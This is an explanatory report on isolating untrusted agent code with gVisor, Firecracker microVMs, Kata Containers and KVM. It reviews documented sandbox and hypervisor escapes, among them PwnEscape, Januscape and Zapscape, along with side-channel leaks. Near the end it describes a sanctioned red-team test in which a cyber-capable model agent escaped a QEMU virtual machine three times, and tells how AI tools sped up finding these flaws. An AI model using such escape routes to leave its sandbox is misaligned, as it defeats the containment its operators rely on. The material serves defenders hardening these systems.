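As of August 2026, gVisor's security record covered 109 vulnerabilities in Linux and related software since 2016 and listed 105 of them as defended, including 24 of the 25 from 2026. The defended flaws include Copy Fail, Fragnesia, DirtyClone and the IPsec half of Dirty Frag, so gVisor would have spared operators much of that spring's emergency patching. The developers chose the entries, mainly from security bulletins for Google's Kubernetes service. Most are bugs in Linux networking code that sandboxed programs cannot reach, so the high score is largely a result of gVisor's design. The record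 is good evidence that gVisor keeps programs away from Linux bugs, but weak evidence of how many bugs the Sentry has.

Of the four exceptions, two involve GPUs, which a later section covers, and a third is Retbleed, a processor flaw that can leak kernel memory and needs a fix outside gVisor. The fourth is the closest to a documented escape. In 2021, a flaw in how runc prepared a container's files let an attacker gain access to the host's file system by swapping a directory for a link at the right moment. runsc handled those file paths similarly and also needed a patch. The Sentry offered no protection because the error happened during setup, before the Sentry was answering the container's calls.

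gVisor's own flaws are recorded elsewhere. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects published vulnerabilities, counts three in 2018, none from 2019 to 2023, one in 2024, three in 2025 and two so far in 2026. These numbers understate how many bugs the Sentry has had. Under the policy in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw that affects only a single sandbox gets no CVE number by default.

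An early flaw in the Sentry's shared-memory code, described in justi.cz's *gvisor lpe* (2018), let an unprivileged program read and change the memory of other programs in its sandbox, including those running as root. An attacker could use it to become root in the sandbox, but it gave no access to the host. The outer layer, the Sentry's seccomp filter, once allowed the Sentry to rename files on the host, according to Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability*. An attacker would have had to take over the Sentry before exploiting this second flaw.

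The later flaws were mostly milder:

- Tenable's *CVE-2023-7258* (2024) describes a counting error that let an attacker crash the sandbox. The attacker had to be root inside it and have permission to mount volumes. A code change fixed the error.
- CVE-2024-10026 was a weakness in how gVisor generated network identifiers. As vuln.today's *CVE 2024 10026* (2025) explains, a remote attacker could work out a local address and an identifier useful for tracking the machine. A patch is available.
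- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes a permissions error in runsc. A process kept root-like rights until it first created another process, so an unprivileged user could access restricted files. The flaw affects versions before 20240325.0.

None of these five flaws, as described, lets a sandboxed program take control of the host. CVE-2026-95702, published on 9 October 2026, may be more serious. stack.watch rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 and describes a use-after-free in gVisor's file system code, which means the code can keep using memory after releasing it. Go normally prevents such errors, but the Sentry itself tracks the memory it gives to sandboxed programs. Operators should treat the flaw as a possible escape until someone shows otherwise, and update to version 20260831.0 or later.

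### Programs that behave differently

Because the Sentry reimplements Linux, some programs behave differently on it or fail. The largest published comparison comes from Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents by reinforcement learning. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports results for 74,379 test cases run under both runc and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% under runc. Under gVisor, it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found.

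About 13% of cases failed even under runc, mostly because of unreliable tests or incomplete build environments. An operator who tried only gVisor could easily blame it for these failures. gVisor's tiny final lead over runc means little for the same reason. On one set of tasks, gVisor beat runc by more than two percentage points before any fixes, which suggests that unreliable tests affect the results more than the remaining incompatibilities do.

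Some sets of cases had larger gaps than the average. In one set of 7,046 cases, 27.73% passed under runc but only 20.49% under gVisor before the fixes. The failures were concentrated in a few software projects, and a single fix could resolve hundreds of them. An operator whose software is unlike anything in Tencent's collection may therefore still encounter an unfixed problem.

Some of the differences were bugs in the Sentry. The terminal program tmux used 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's container under gVisor and almost none under runc, because the Sentry changed a value that Linux leaves unchanged. Other failures came from missing system calls or files under /proc. gVisor's slower system calls also exposed timing errors in the build tools Gradle and CMake, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the tools themselves.

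gVisor's developers do not aim for full compatibility and deliberately leave out specialised kernel features. They are still adding features to the Sentry, and in September 2026 they announced support for systemd, the service manager that starts most full Linux systems, and for the kernel features it needs. Each addition lets more programs run but also gives hostile code more of the Sentry to attack.

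### What the host kernel still does

The Sentry keeps track of the sandbox's processes, but the host kernel schedules their threads and supplies their memory. A sandbox can return memory and processor time to the host when it no longer needs them, which is more efficient than reserving a fixed share for a virtual machine. But gVisor has no separate defence against a script that tries to use up the machine's resources, so it relies on the host's control groups, as a container does.

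Some attacks on a kernel need no system call, because the processor also switches to kernel code when a program touches memory that is not yet available or triggers certain other events. gVisor's developers cite POPSS, a flaw in the handling of such events that an attacker could exploit just by running native code. Under Systrap, the sandboxed program is an ordinary process on the host's processor, so the host kernel handles these events before the Sentry is involved. The KVM platform adds a hardware-enforced boundary between the program and the host, but there is no separate Linux kernel inside it, so the Sentry has to act as the kernel there.

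gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", though its developers also warn about the risks of device emulation, which gVisor does without.

### WebAssembly and language isolates

Willison (2026), recommending Luis Cardoso's guide to AI sandboxes, distinguishes containers, microVMs and gVisor from WebAssembly and isolates, which confine code within a language runtime. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. The runtime checks a WebAssembly program before running it, and the program can access only its own memory and call only the functions the runtime provides, so it can't open a file unless one of those functions does. An isolate is a separate instance of a language engine, usually for JavaScript, with its own memory but often in the same process as other isolates. Both suit short calculations and data transformations,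 but neither provides an ordinary Linux environment in which an agent can open a shell, install system packages and start other programs. The npm install script expects to run under Node.js with access to files and processes, so an operator would have to supply substitutes for these, and any part of the package compiled for Linux would need a WebAssembly version. The runtime is also part of the attack surface, and a program that exploits a bug in it gains whatever access the surrounding process has.

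## Virtual machines and microVMs: giving each sandbox its own kernel

A virtual machine runs a complete Linux kernel for the sandbox, so it avoids most of the compatibility problems of gVisor's reimplementation. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in a Firecracker microVM, except programs that need particular hardware. The guest kernel can offer all its features to the sandboxed code because the operator does not rely on that kernel for protection. The hypervisor and the VMM must treat everything in the guest, including its kernel, as hostile.

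### How the processor confines a guest

A processor runs the kernel and ordinary programs at different privilege levels. Intel's and AMD's virtualization features add another division, between a root mode for the host and a non-root mode for guests. A guest kernel in non-root mode controls the guest's programs but not the host. Most of its instructions run directly on the processor, without KVM intervening. When the npm install script makes a system call, the processor switches from the script to the guest kernel without involving the host.

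Some operations do involve the host. For each virtual processor, KVM prepares a control structure that stores the guest's state and lists the operations that the guest may not carry out on its own. AMD's version includes a table of the processor's special settings, with one bit for permission to read each setting and another for permission to change it (Wilhelm, 2021). The guest runs until it attempts a restricted operation or until something else, such as a signal from a physical device, needs the host's attention. The processor then performs a VM exit, in which it saves part of the guest's state, returns to root mode and resumes KVM. KVM handles the cause itself or passes it to the VMM, then restarts the guest.

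Memory needs a separate mechanism. A kernel keeps page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. The guest kernel keeps such tables too, but the "physical" locations in them are only the guest's own numbering. The processor translates these into real locations using a second set of page tables, which KVM controls and the guest cannot change. KVM might map page 12 of one guest to page 90,412 of the host's memory, and page 12 of another guest to a different page. Intel calls this second set Extended Page Tables, and AMD calls it Nested Page Tables.

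If the install script uses Copy Fail to take over the guest kernel, it can rewrite all of the guest's page tables, but it still cannot access memory outside the guest. When KVM's tables have no entry for a location, the processor triggers a VM exit instead of accessing memory. The guest also has its own page cache, so the exploit alters only the guest's copies of files.

Linux treats each KVM virtual machine as an ordinary process, the VMM, whose memory includes the guest's. The host can therefore use control groups to limit a guest's memory and processor time, as it does for a container.

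### The packet's path to the host

When the script sends its packet, the guest kernel's network code assembles it and passes it to the driver for a virtual network card. The card usually follows virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in virtual machines, which is much simpler than imitating a real network card. The driver leaves the packet in guest memory and adds the packet's address and length to a queue that the VMM can also read. The driver then writes to one of the virtual card's registers to signal that the packet is ready.

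That write causes a VM exit, and KVM notifies the VMM. According to the browser-hosting company Browserbase, Firecracker has a dedicated thread that handles the devices and empties the queue, while other threads run the virtual processors. The VMM has to check every address and length in the queue, since a hostile guest kernel can write anything there and may change an entry while the VMM is reading it. The VMM then writes the packet to a TAP device, a virtual network interface on the host. The host kernel applies its firewall rules and forwards the packet as if it had arrived over a cable.

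Some systems use vhost-net, a helper inside the host kernel that reads the queue directly. This is faster because packets don't pass through the VMM process. But privileged kernel code then interprets the guest's queue, so a bug there can give an attacker control of the whole host rather than one confined process.

The host kernel still processes data that the guest controls. With each network packet, virtio also carries instructions for handling it, such as where to fill in a checksum. The PwnEscape flaw, published in October 2026, was in the host network code that handles these checksum instructions, and researchers used it to escape from a Firecracker microVM without exploiting KVM, according to CNews' *Где остановится атака*, a Russian article on virtualization security. A virtual machine reduces this kind of exposure but does not remove it. Agache and colleagues cite research showing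 that a program in a virtual machine causes the host kernel to run fewer of its functions than one running directly on the host.

Reading a file exposes less of the host's code. The guest kernel's own file system code finds the file on a virtual disk and requests numbered blocks, which the VMM reads from an image file on the host. The host does not interpret the guest's file names or folders. Firecracker's designers offered only virtual disks to avoid exposing the host's file system code, which is large and complex. The drawback for a coding agent is that someone has to copy the project into the virtual machine and copy the results out. Other VMMs can share a host folder through a device called virtio-fs. This is more convenient, but software on the host then has to handle file requests from the guest, and a writable folder carries the same risks as in a container.

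The agent's software also needs a channel for sending commands into the virtual machine and receiving their output. In Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short programs for customers, a manager process on the host exchanges these messages with each microVM over a network connection. Agache and colleagues identify the protocol for this connection as important for security, because the manager serves many customers while each microVM runs one customer's code. An agent platform has the same weak point if its host software trusts the replies from a virtual machine.

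### QEMU, Firecracker and the jailer

VMMs differ mainly in how many devices they emulate. QEMU can emulate more than 40, which lets it run old operating systems and imitate several kinds of computer but also gives it a large attack surface. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that QEMU may need up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu release examined. Wilhelm wrote in 2021 that most disclosed vulnerabilities in KVM-based systems, and all publicly available exploits until his own, affected QEMU and its devices rather than KVM itself.

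A guest can attack only the devices its virtual machine has, so an operator can make QEMU safer by configuring fewer of them. QEMU's *‘microvm’ virtual platform (microvm)* describes a minimal machine type that QEMU's developers modelled on Firecracker. This machine type has up to eight virtio devices and leaves out PCI, the standard way for a computer to find and connect to its devices.

Amazon's engineers went further and replaced QEMU with Firecracker. They started with crosvm, Google's VMM for Chrome OS, and ended up with less than half as much code. In 2020, Firecracker's whole virtio disk took about 1,400 lines, and its partial keyboard controller took fewer than 50. Firecracker had no BIOS, the built-in software that starts an ordinary PC, and could not run Windows or move a running virtual machine to another host. Amazon accepted these omissions because its customers' programs needed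 only Linux.

Firecracker is written in Rust, which guards against memory errors, as Go does for gVisor. Wilhelm thinks this rules out most of the bugs researchers had found in older VMMs, but not logic errors or incorrect use of KVM.

Since then, Firecracker 1.14 has added a device that presents storage as memory and a way to add memory to a running virtual machine. Version 1.16 includes a preview of adding disks and network cards to a running guest through PCI, which the original design left out. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a serious flaw in PCI support, an out-of-bounds write that might let a guest's root user crash the VMM or, under additional conditions, run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. An operator who wants the small attack surface of 2020 should check which devices are switched on.

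A companion program called the jailer restricts Firecracker before the guest starts, to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the VMM. It gives Firecracker its own process and network namespaces and a file tree containing little beyond the Firecracker program, the TAP device and the virtual machine's disk image. It also drops Firecracker's privileges and applies a seccomp filter. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls, with further limits on their arguments, and 30 device commands, 22 of which Firecracker needed to control KVM.

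These kernel features also confine containers, but they work better here. Docker's default filter has to suit almost any program, whereas the jailer confines a single known one, so its filter can allow far fewer system calls. An attacker who controls Firecracker then needs another flaw in host code that those calls or the guest's packets can reach. Wilhelm points out that KVM can't be restricted this way because it runs with the host kernel's full privileges.

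Cloud Hypervisor, another VMM written in Rust, shares much of Firecracker's code but adds shared folders, device passthrough and the ability to change how much memory and how many processors a running guest has. Microsoft Azure uses Microsoft's own hypervisor, Hyper-V. According to Wilhelm, almost all other large cloud providers use KVM.

### Kata Containers

Firecracker does not handle container images or choose which machine runs each sandbox. Kata Containers connects VMMs such as Firecracker to the tools that do, so an operator can keep using Kubernetes and ordinary images. Kubernetes groups closely related containers into a pod. Kata Containers starts a virtual machine for each pod and runs the containers as processes inside it, using the guest kernel's namespaces and control groups. With Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, an operator can select Kata by setting one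 field in the pod's description, as with gVisor.

Containers in the same pod share the guest kernel, so a kernel exploit in one exposes the rest. An operator should therefore put a service that holds credentials in a different pod from the agent's code.

Kata works with QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball, a VMM built into Kata's newer runtime. Kata's developers recommend Dragonball for most users because it starts quickly and uses few resources. It runs in the same process as the rest of the runtime, which avoids the overhead of communication between processes. However, a guest that took over Dragonball would also control the process that manages its containers, so the operator has to restrict that whole process. Firecracker under Kata lacks shared folders and passthrough, and it supports only part of the interface that Kubernetes uses.

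Amazon's Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's programs, called functions. Amazon's engineers disliked having to trade security against compatibility in the containers, and found it hard to pack work efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines. They moved to microVMs, each of which serves a single function. Lambda reuses a microVM for later calls to the same function for up to 12 hours, so one call can contaminate later ones, as in any reused sandbox. *SideKernel* lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial agent platforms that use microVMs.

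### Running a microVM on a rented cloud machine

Most companies that host agents rent their computers, and a standard cloud machine is itself a virtual machine. Kata Containers therefore "requires nested virtualization or bare metal" (a whole physical computer). Firecracker has the same requirement because it needs KVM.

*Janus* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) explains why cloud platforms often prefer virtual machines to bare metal. Physical machines take a long time to become available, so a platform has to keep enough running for peak demand, and many sit idle the rest of the time. With virtual machines, it can rent more as demand rises and release them afterwards. The number of agent sandboxes can also rise suddenly, for example when a training run starts thousands of tasks at once.

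Amazon was late to offer nested virtualization on its EC2 cloud machines. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer asking for it in 2018, when Azure already had it. According to Akaike, in *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available*, Amazon added it on 12 February 2026, before which customers had to rent bare-metal machines, which cost considerably more. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* still suggests evaluating bare metal for delay-sensitive work. Agache and colleagues ran Lambda's microVMs on bare metal.

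Nesting is complicated because the processor has only one root mode, and the cloud provider's hypervisor occupies it. The agent platform's hypervisor runs in non-root mode, along with the microVMs it manages. When it tries to start a microVM, a VM exit transfers control to the provider's hypervisor, which checks the control structure that the platform prepared, builds a real one from it and starts the microVM. Every VM exit from the microVM also goes first to the provider's hypervisor, which passes it to the platform's hypervisor if necessary.

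Memory is harder still. There are now three sets of page tables, belonging to the microVM, the platform's hypervisor and the provider's hypervisor, but the processor can follow only two. In KVM's usual method, the provider's hypervisor merges the last two sets into one. Suppose the microVM uses a page that is missing from the merged table:

1. The processor exits to the provider's hypervisor, which passes the fault to the platform's hypervisor.
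2. The platform's hypervisor tries to add the page to its own table. The provider has write-protected that table in order to track changes, so this causes another exit, and the provider's hypervisor makes the change.
3. The platform's hypervisor tries to resume the microVM, which again requires the provider's hypervisor.
4. The microVM tries the page again and faults, and the provider's hypervisor finally updates the merged table.

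All of this code is extra attack surface. Ordinary guests rarely use it, and Wilhelm notes that it has to imitate the processor's virtualization instructions exactly, which leaves room for subtle errors. He found his KVM escape in the nested code for AMD processors. In *Januscape*, Kim (2026) describes another escape, in code that KVM uses to build merged page tables, and warns that it threatens clouds that offer nested virtualization to untrusted customers. iximiuz Labs, the training site behind *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, turned off nested virtualization after a series of KVM and Linux flaws, which made its Firecracker course unavailable.

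The danger to an agent platform depends on who controls the virtualization features. If the platform uses them to run microVMs, the agent's code can affect the provider's nested-virtualization code only indirectly, through the microVM's exits and memory use. An attacker who escapes from the microVM gains control of the rented machine and every other sandbox on it, and can then attack the nested-virtualization code directly. AWS takes responsibility for isolating rented machines from each other, but leaves the nested virtual machines inside them to the customer.

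The risk is greater if the platform lets the agent itself use virtualization, for example to run an Android emulator. Code in the sandbox can then immediately prepare its own control structures and look for flaws. KVM enables nested virtualization by default, so operators whose agents do not need it should turn it off on the physical host or hide it from the guests.

Platforms can avoid some of this. gVisor needs no virtualization support when it uses Systrap. Lai and colleagues also describe PVM, in which the platform's hypervisor switches to and from the microVM in software, without going through the provider's hypervisor. PVM runs the microVM's kernel at the privilege level of an ordinary program and protects it with separate page tables, so its isolation depends more on the platform's own software. Lai and colleagues' own system, Janus, also switches in software but leaves memory translation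 to the provider's hypervisor, so it works only where the provider has added support for it.

### KVM inside Linux, or a separate hypervisor

KVM relies on the Linux kernel's scheduler, memory management and drivers. Firecracker's designers saw this as an advantage because a good scheduler can take decades to develop and Amazon's operators already knew how to run and troubleshoot Linux. The designers acknowledged that this approach requires trusting more code than a smaller hypervisor would.

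Xen, the other major open-source hypervisor, starts before any operating system and has its own scheduler and memory management. It leaves administration and most device handling to a privileged virtual machine called dom0, which normally runs Linux. The CNews article, which leans towards Xen, argues that this gives full privileges to much less code. Xen can also run device drivers and device emulators in separate virtual machines, so that a flaw in one of them does not automatically expose dom0. The article concedes that operators have to set up this separation and that the Xen Project regularly publishes vulnerabilities in Xen.

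On a KVM host, an attacker who exploits a flaw in Linux's network code, like the one behind PwnEscape, gains control of the host kernel and every guest. On Xen, the same code may be running in dom0. The attacker would not control the hypervisor, but dom0 creates the other virtual machines and usually handles their disks and network traffic, so the damage could be nearly as bad. Xen has a clear advantage against such a flaw only if the operator has moved network handling into a separate virtual machine with little access to anything else.

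KVM also has some separation, since Firecracker emulates devices in a process that the jailer confines. Wilhelm judged KVM's own attack surface to be significantly smaller than that of a default QEMU configuration. The weak point is the rest of the host kernel, especially the network and storage code that handles a guest's requests after the VMM has processed them.

Few agent platforms can make this choice freely, because Firecracker and all the other VMMs that Kata supports run on KVM. Operators can still reduce the exposure by using the host only to run sandboxes and leaving out kernel modules it does not need, such as those for unused network protocols. They also have to keep the host kernel patched, including the parts unrelated to virtualization.

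## How virtual machine isolation has failed

Hostile code in a virtual machine can attack either the VMM or the host kernel, including KVM. Researchers focused on the VMM for years, until Wilhelm published his KVM escape in 2021. Four Linux escapes published between June and October 2026 all attacked the host kernel.

### VENOM and the emulated floppy drive

In May 2015, Jason Geffner of the security firm CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), a flaw in the floppy disk controller that QEMU emulates. The controller stored commands in a fixed-size buffer, and for some commands it did not correctly track how full the buffer was. A guest could write past the end of the buffer and run code in the QEMU process on the host. The attacker generally needed root in the guest to send commands to the controller.

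The flaw had been in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller since 2004, though hardly anyone still used virtual floppy disks when it was found. It also affected Xen systems that used QEMU's devices. Removing the floppy drive from a virtual machine's settings did not help, because an unrelated bug kept the controller running. QEMU's developers fixed the flaw by forcing every access to stay within the controller's buffer.

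Firecracker's designers left out old devices to avoid flaws like this one. Emulated devices remain a good target in hypervisors that still have them. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes how a team prepared to break out of a major hypervisor at a hacking contest. The team considered attacking emulated devices, the host's virtio code and nested virtualization, and chose emulated devices partly because they handle the most attacker-controlled input for their size.

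A 2026 bug in Firecracker's PCI support showed that even a small VMM can have such a flaw. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the bug and says that PCI support is off by default.

### ITScape: an interrupt controller inside the kernel

The host kernel, rather than the VMM, emulates some devices, mostly for speed. One is the Interrupt Translation Service on Arm machines, which turns device messages into interrupts and directs them to the right processor. ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), published in June 2026, is a race condition in KVM's version of this service, a bug whose outcome depends on the timing of overlapping operations.

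Kim calls *ITScape* the first public research on escaping from KVM on Arm. The attacker needs kernel privileges in the guest, which a cloud customer with root on a rented machine usually has. The attack does not require nested virtualization. Because the flaw is in KVM, a successful attacker gains host kernel privileges, whereas VENOM gave control of a QEMU process that the operator could confine.

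Kim's public demonstration ran a command as root on the host, but it used an emulated Arm computer and a KVM test program that sets up part of the attack from the host. An attacker in a real cloud would have to do that part from inside the guest and adapt the attack to the provider's kernel. Kim says he has an exploit that does so and is not releasing it. The flaw entered Linux in April 2024, and Kim's patch of 5 June 2026 fixed it.

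### Januscape and Zapscape: old code that nesting brings back

KVM merges page tables for nested virtualization using code called the shadow MMU, which dates from before processors could translate guest memory themselves. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, points out that most standard deployments skip this code. Nested virtualization puts it back into use, and he thinks few people reviewed it because it is optional.

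Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), disclosed on 6 July 2026, is a use-after-free bug in KVM's shadow MMU that affects Intel and AMD machines. KVM could reuse a page table for the wrong purpose and later keep referring to memory it had released. According to Kim, the attacker needs root in the guest and a host that offers nested virtualization. The flaw entered Linux in August 2010. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes the fix as one added line that makes KVM check a page table's role as well as its location before reusing it.

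The public demonstration only crashes the host (The Hacker News, 2026), but Kim claims that a second, unreleased exploit runs code on the host. Google's kvmCTF programme, which gives researchers access to a KVM lab and pays them for successful attacks, paid $250,000 for Januscape (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). This supports Kim's claim, because $250,000 is the reward Google lists for a full escape.

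The flaw also matters on machines that run no hostile guests. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar systems, any user can open the interface to KVM. According to Kim's announcement, published by Openwall (2026), an ordinary user could use that access to exploit the flaw and become root.

Red Hat suggested turning off nested virtualization as a temporary measure. The lasting fix is a new host kernel, which a cloud customer cannot install. OVHcloud's *Patch-Kampagne für CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape)* describes how the hosting company patched its hosts. It runs about a million virtual machines on tens of thousands of servers, and its engineers crashed an unpatched test host in about two minutes. On its cheaper service, one such crash would take down several hundred customers' machines. The company added the fix to its own kernels rather than wait for official ones, and updated all its KVM hosts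 within a week. It ruled out live patching, which changes a running kernel without a restart, partly because allowing it would weaken the kernel's protections.

Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) followed on 6 August, in the same subsystem but with a different cause. While handling a memory fault, KVM checked that its top-level page table was still valid and then freed some memory, which could invalidate that table. With the fix, KVM frees the memory before checking the table.

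The attacker again needs root in the guest and nested virtualization. On Intel processors, but not on AMD, the host must also offer the guest two different page table depths. Kim suggests in *Zapscape* that an attacker without root in the guest could first use a flaw such as Dirty Frag to get it. This affects agent sandboxes in particular, because an agent running as an ordinary user on an outdated guest kernel may need only one public exploit to get root.

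Kim published the complete Zapscape attack, which creates a file as root on the host. He tested it on an emulated AMD computer and says moving it to a real cloud takes some adaptation but is "not a difficult task". The Hacker News reported that Linux developers merged the fix on 21 July, ten days after Kim's report. On the day of publication, Debian still listed its stable release's kernels as vulnerable, so anyone could read the exploit before many operators could install an official update.

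Amazon engineers had found another use-after-free in the shadow MMU by fuzzing (feeding software large amounts of malformed input). Openwall's *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (2026), from March, lists nested virtualization as one of two ways to reach the flaw. Three such flaws in the same code in about five months give operators good reason to treat nested virtualization as a risk even when all known flaws are patched. Kim expects more KVM vulnerabilities and recommends that operators set up a regular process for patching hosts.

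### PwnEscape: a flaw in the host's network code

Januscape and Zapscape do not work against an agent sandbox that hides nested virtualization from its guests, but PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) requires only a virtual network card, which nearly every useful sandbox has.

The flaw came to light through a contest run by Vercel, which hosts web applications and sells sandboxes for agents' code. Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of the sandboxes. Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* gives the dates as 18 August to 1 September 2026. Each sandbox was a container inside a Firecracker microVM on a bare-metal Amazon machine. Vercel regarded the microVM as the boundary and assumed that an attacker might control the guest kernel, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Contestants could target the host, other customers' sandboxes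 or the firewall outside the microVM. They had to demonstrate a break in the boundary, and Vercel did not pay for findings based only on reading code.

Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai won $50,000, the highest reward for a single report. Vercel's chief executive announced a "KVM zero day", meaning a flaw in KVM unknown to its developers, and Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* repeated the description before any technical details were public. The details, published in October, showed that the flaw was in the host kernel's code for IPv4 (the older and still common version of the internet's addressing system), not in KVM or Firecracker.

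A guest can tell the host where to write a packet's checksum, a number used to detect damage. Linux checked each packet's header when the packet arrived but did not check that the checksum would be written outside the header. When the kernel later filled in the checksum, it could overwrite the length stated in the header. Other network code then relied on the new length, read past the end of the packet and sent the adjacent host memory out with it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the data changes between the check and the use. In *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, Gerke traces the flaw to a version of Linux from 2008.

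Reports differ on what privileges the attacker needs inside the guest. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* says none are necessary, while Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* says the attacker needs high privileges. The Linux kernel team rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, but Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The guest kernel normally writes the checksum instructions, so an ordinary program would probably need root or a kernel exploit first. Many agent sandboxes give the agent root anyway, so the difference matters little to their operators.

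### What the researchers showed, and where

Yibelo demonstrated a leak of host memory on Vercel's production systems. Vercel says the leak exposed about 32 bytes per packet. An attacker can repeat such a leak many times, and the host's memory may contain other customers' data or keys, but the attacker can only read memory, not change it. Early coverage quoted a bounty notice about a full escape to the Amazon host, with access to other tenants' data, which is more than Vercel has confirmed on its production systems.

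The researchers took over a host only in their own laboratory, where they also changed chosen parts of the host kernel's memory and ran code as root. Their tests crashed a server and the virtual machines on it. The first public report described the leak but withheld the steps for using it to take control of the host.

In a follow-up demonstration in November, an exploit run inside a Firecracker guest gained root on the host. iTnews reported that the exploit made the Firecracker process run the attacker's code while the guest continued to work normally. Yibelo had started Firecracker as root and without the jailer, which is not how production systems are meant to run it. Under the jailer, the same attack would have ended in an unprivileged process with few system calls available.

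The jailer may not stop PwnEscape. The host kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, and the exploit could already write to that kernel's memory, so a more ambitious attacker might remove the restrictions or attack the kernel directly. The demonstration did not test this, so an operator should rely on the kernel update to prevent the attack and expect the jailer only to make it harder.

AWS said on 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and that customers did not need to do anything. This is consistent with Vercel's finding, because a company that rents a bare-metal machine and runs its own microVMs chooses and maintains its own host kernel. These companies had to patch and restart their hosts.

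### Fixing PwnEscape

Linux's network developers accepted a fix on 8 October, and it reached the main kernel on 14 October. It drops packets whose checksum would be written into the IPv4 header. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* says the check applies at five places in the network code. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, called the change an additional safeguard, with a broader check of the guest's packet instructions still to come. Operators should expect at least one more update.

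By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels and Red Hat had fixed some of its products, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on fixes. The hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers, and its competitor Hetzner installed a temporary filter in the running kernel. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999* warns against judging by the kernel's version number, because distributions often add a security fix to an older version. An administrator has to look up the exact package in the distribution's security notices and make sure the host has restarted into it.

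No published report confirms malicious use of PwnEscape, but secrecy gave little protection. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at Perplexity AI, said he rediscovered the flaw in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty. The only hint he gave his AI assistant was "VirtIO". Yibelo said rediscovery had become much easier once developers discussed the problem on public mailing lists.

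### How much of the work the models did

Yibelo's team said it found PwnEscape in three days with less than $700 of model use. Its experimental research system, Omega-Pwn, relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The $700 is pwn.ai's own figure and excludes the time and experience of the people who directed the investigation, checked the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results. The figure is still a warning, because the same kind of search used to require weeks of expert reading.

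Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) describes a test in which the security firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, to which it had preview access, to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Debian computer. The agent succeeded three times. It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host kernel. After the tester updated the host, it used flaws that were public but not yet fixed in Debian's packages, or that nobody had classified as security problems. The tester then built QEMU and its supporting software from the latest source, and the agent found several new flaws and escaped again.

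According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the agent escaped through Januscape in the first run, and in the third it combined three new flaws with a kernel bug that Debian had not yet fixed. The agent worked for about 12 hours in total, while the tester mainly restarted the host after it froze. The host was a single ordinary development machine with a full QEMU, so the result gives little indication of how long a hardened Firecracker host would last. It does show that prompt patching was not enough to protect the machine tested.

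Krell predicted in July that automated analysis would uncover more bugs 10 to 15 years old over the next 12 to 18 months. PwnEscape, an 18-year-old bug, emerged within three months. There is not yet a standard reward for such discoveries. Google paid five times as much for Januscape as Vercel paid for PwnEscape, and Vercel's chief technology officer has suggested a shared fund to reward people who find flaws that affect the whole industry.

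### Leaks that need no escape

Tenants on the same machine share its processor as well as its kernel, and a guest can sometimes learn secrets from the processor without exploiting a software bug. A leak through a measurable effect of a computation, such as how long it takes, is called a side channel.

The best-known side channels come from speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early to save time. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can find these traces by timing memory accesses. A branch predictor makes the predictions based on code that ran earlier, including other people's code. In the Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, an attacker trains the predictor so that the victim's program briefly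 handles a secret in a way that leaves a trace.

Researchers at ETH Zurich applied this to virtual machines in *VMScape* (2025). Processors and Linux already kept a guest from influencing predictions made for the host kernel, but they did not protect the VMM, which is an ordinary program, in the same way. A guest could train the predictor, cause a VM exit that handed work to QEMU, and recover parts of QEMU's memory. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the researchers read about 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk encryption key. The problem affected AMD processors from the first Zen to Zen 5, and Intel's Coffee Lake processors.

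The attack can only read memory, not change it, and the memory it reads belongs to the VMM process serving the attacker's own guest. That process may hold the provider's keys but does not usually hold other tenants' memory. At the measured rate, the attack leaks less than two kilobytes per minute, and the attacker must also find where the secret is stored. The attack is therefore difficult to carry out from a sandbox that exists for only a few minutes.

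Linux's fix clears the branch predictor after a guest runs and before the VMM resumes. The researchers measured a slowdown of about 1% on common workloads. The slowdown is larger when the guest makes heavy use of emulated devices, because each request to the VMM may require clearing the predictor again.

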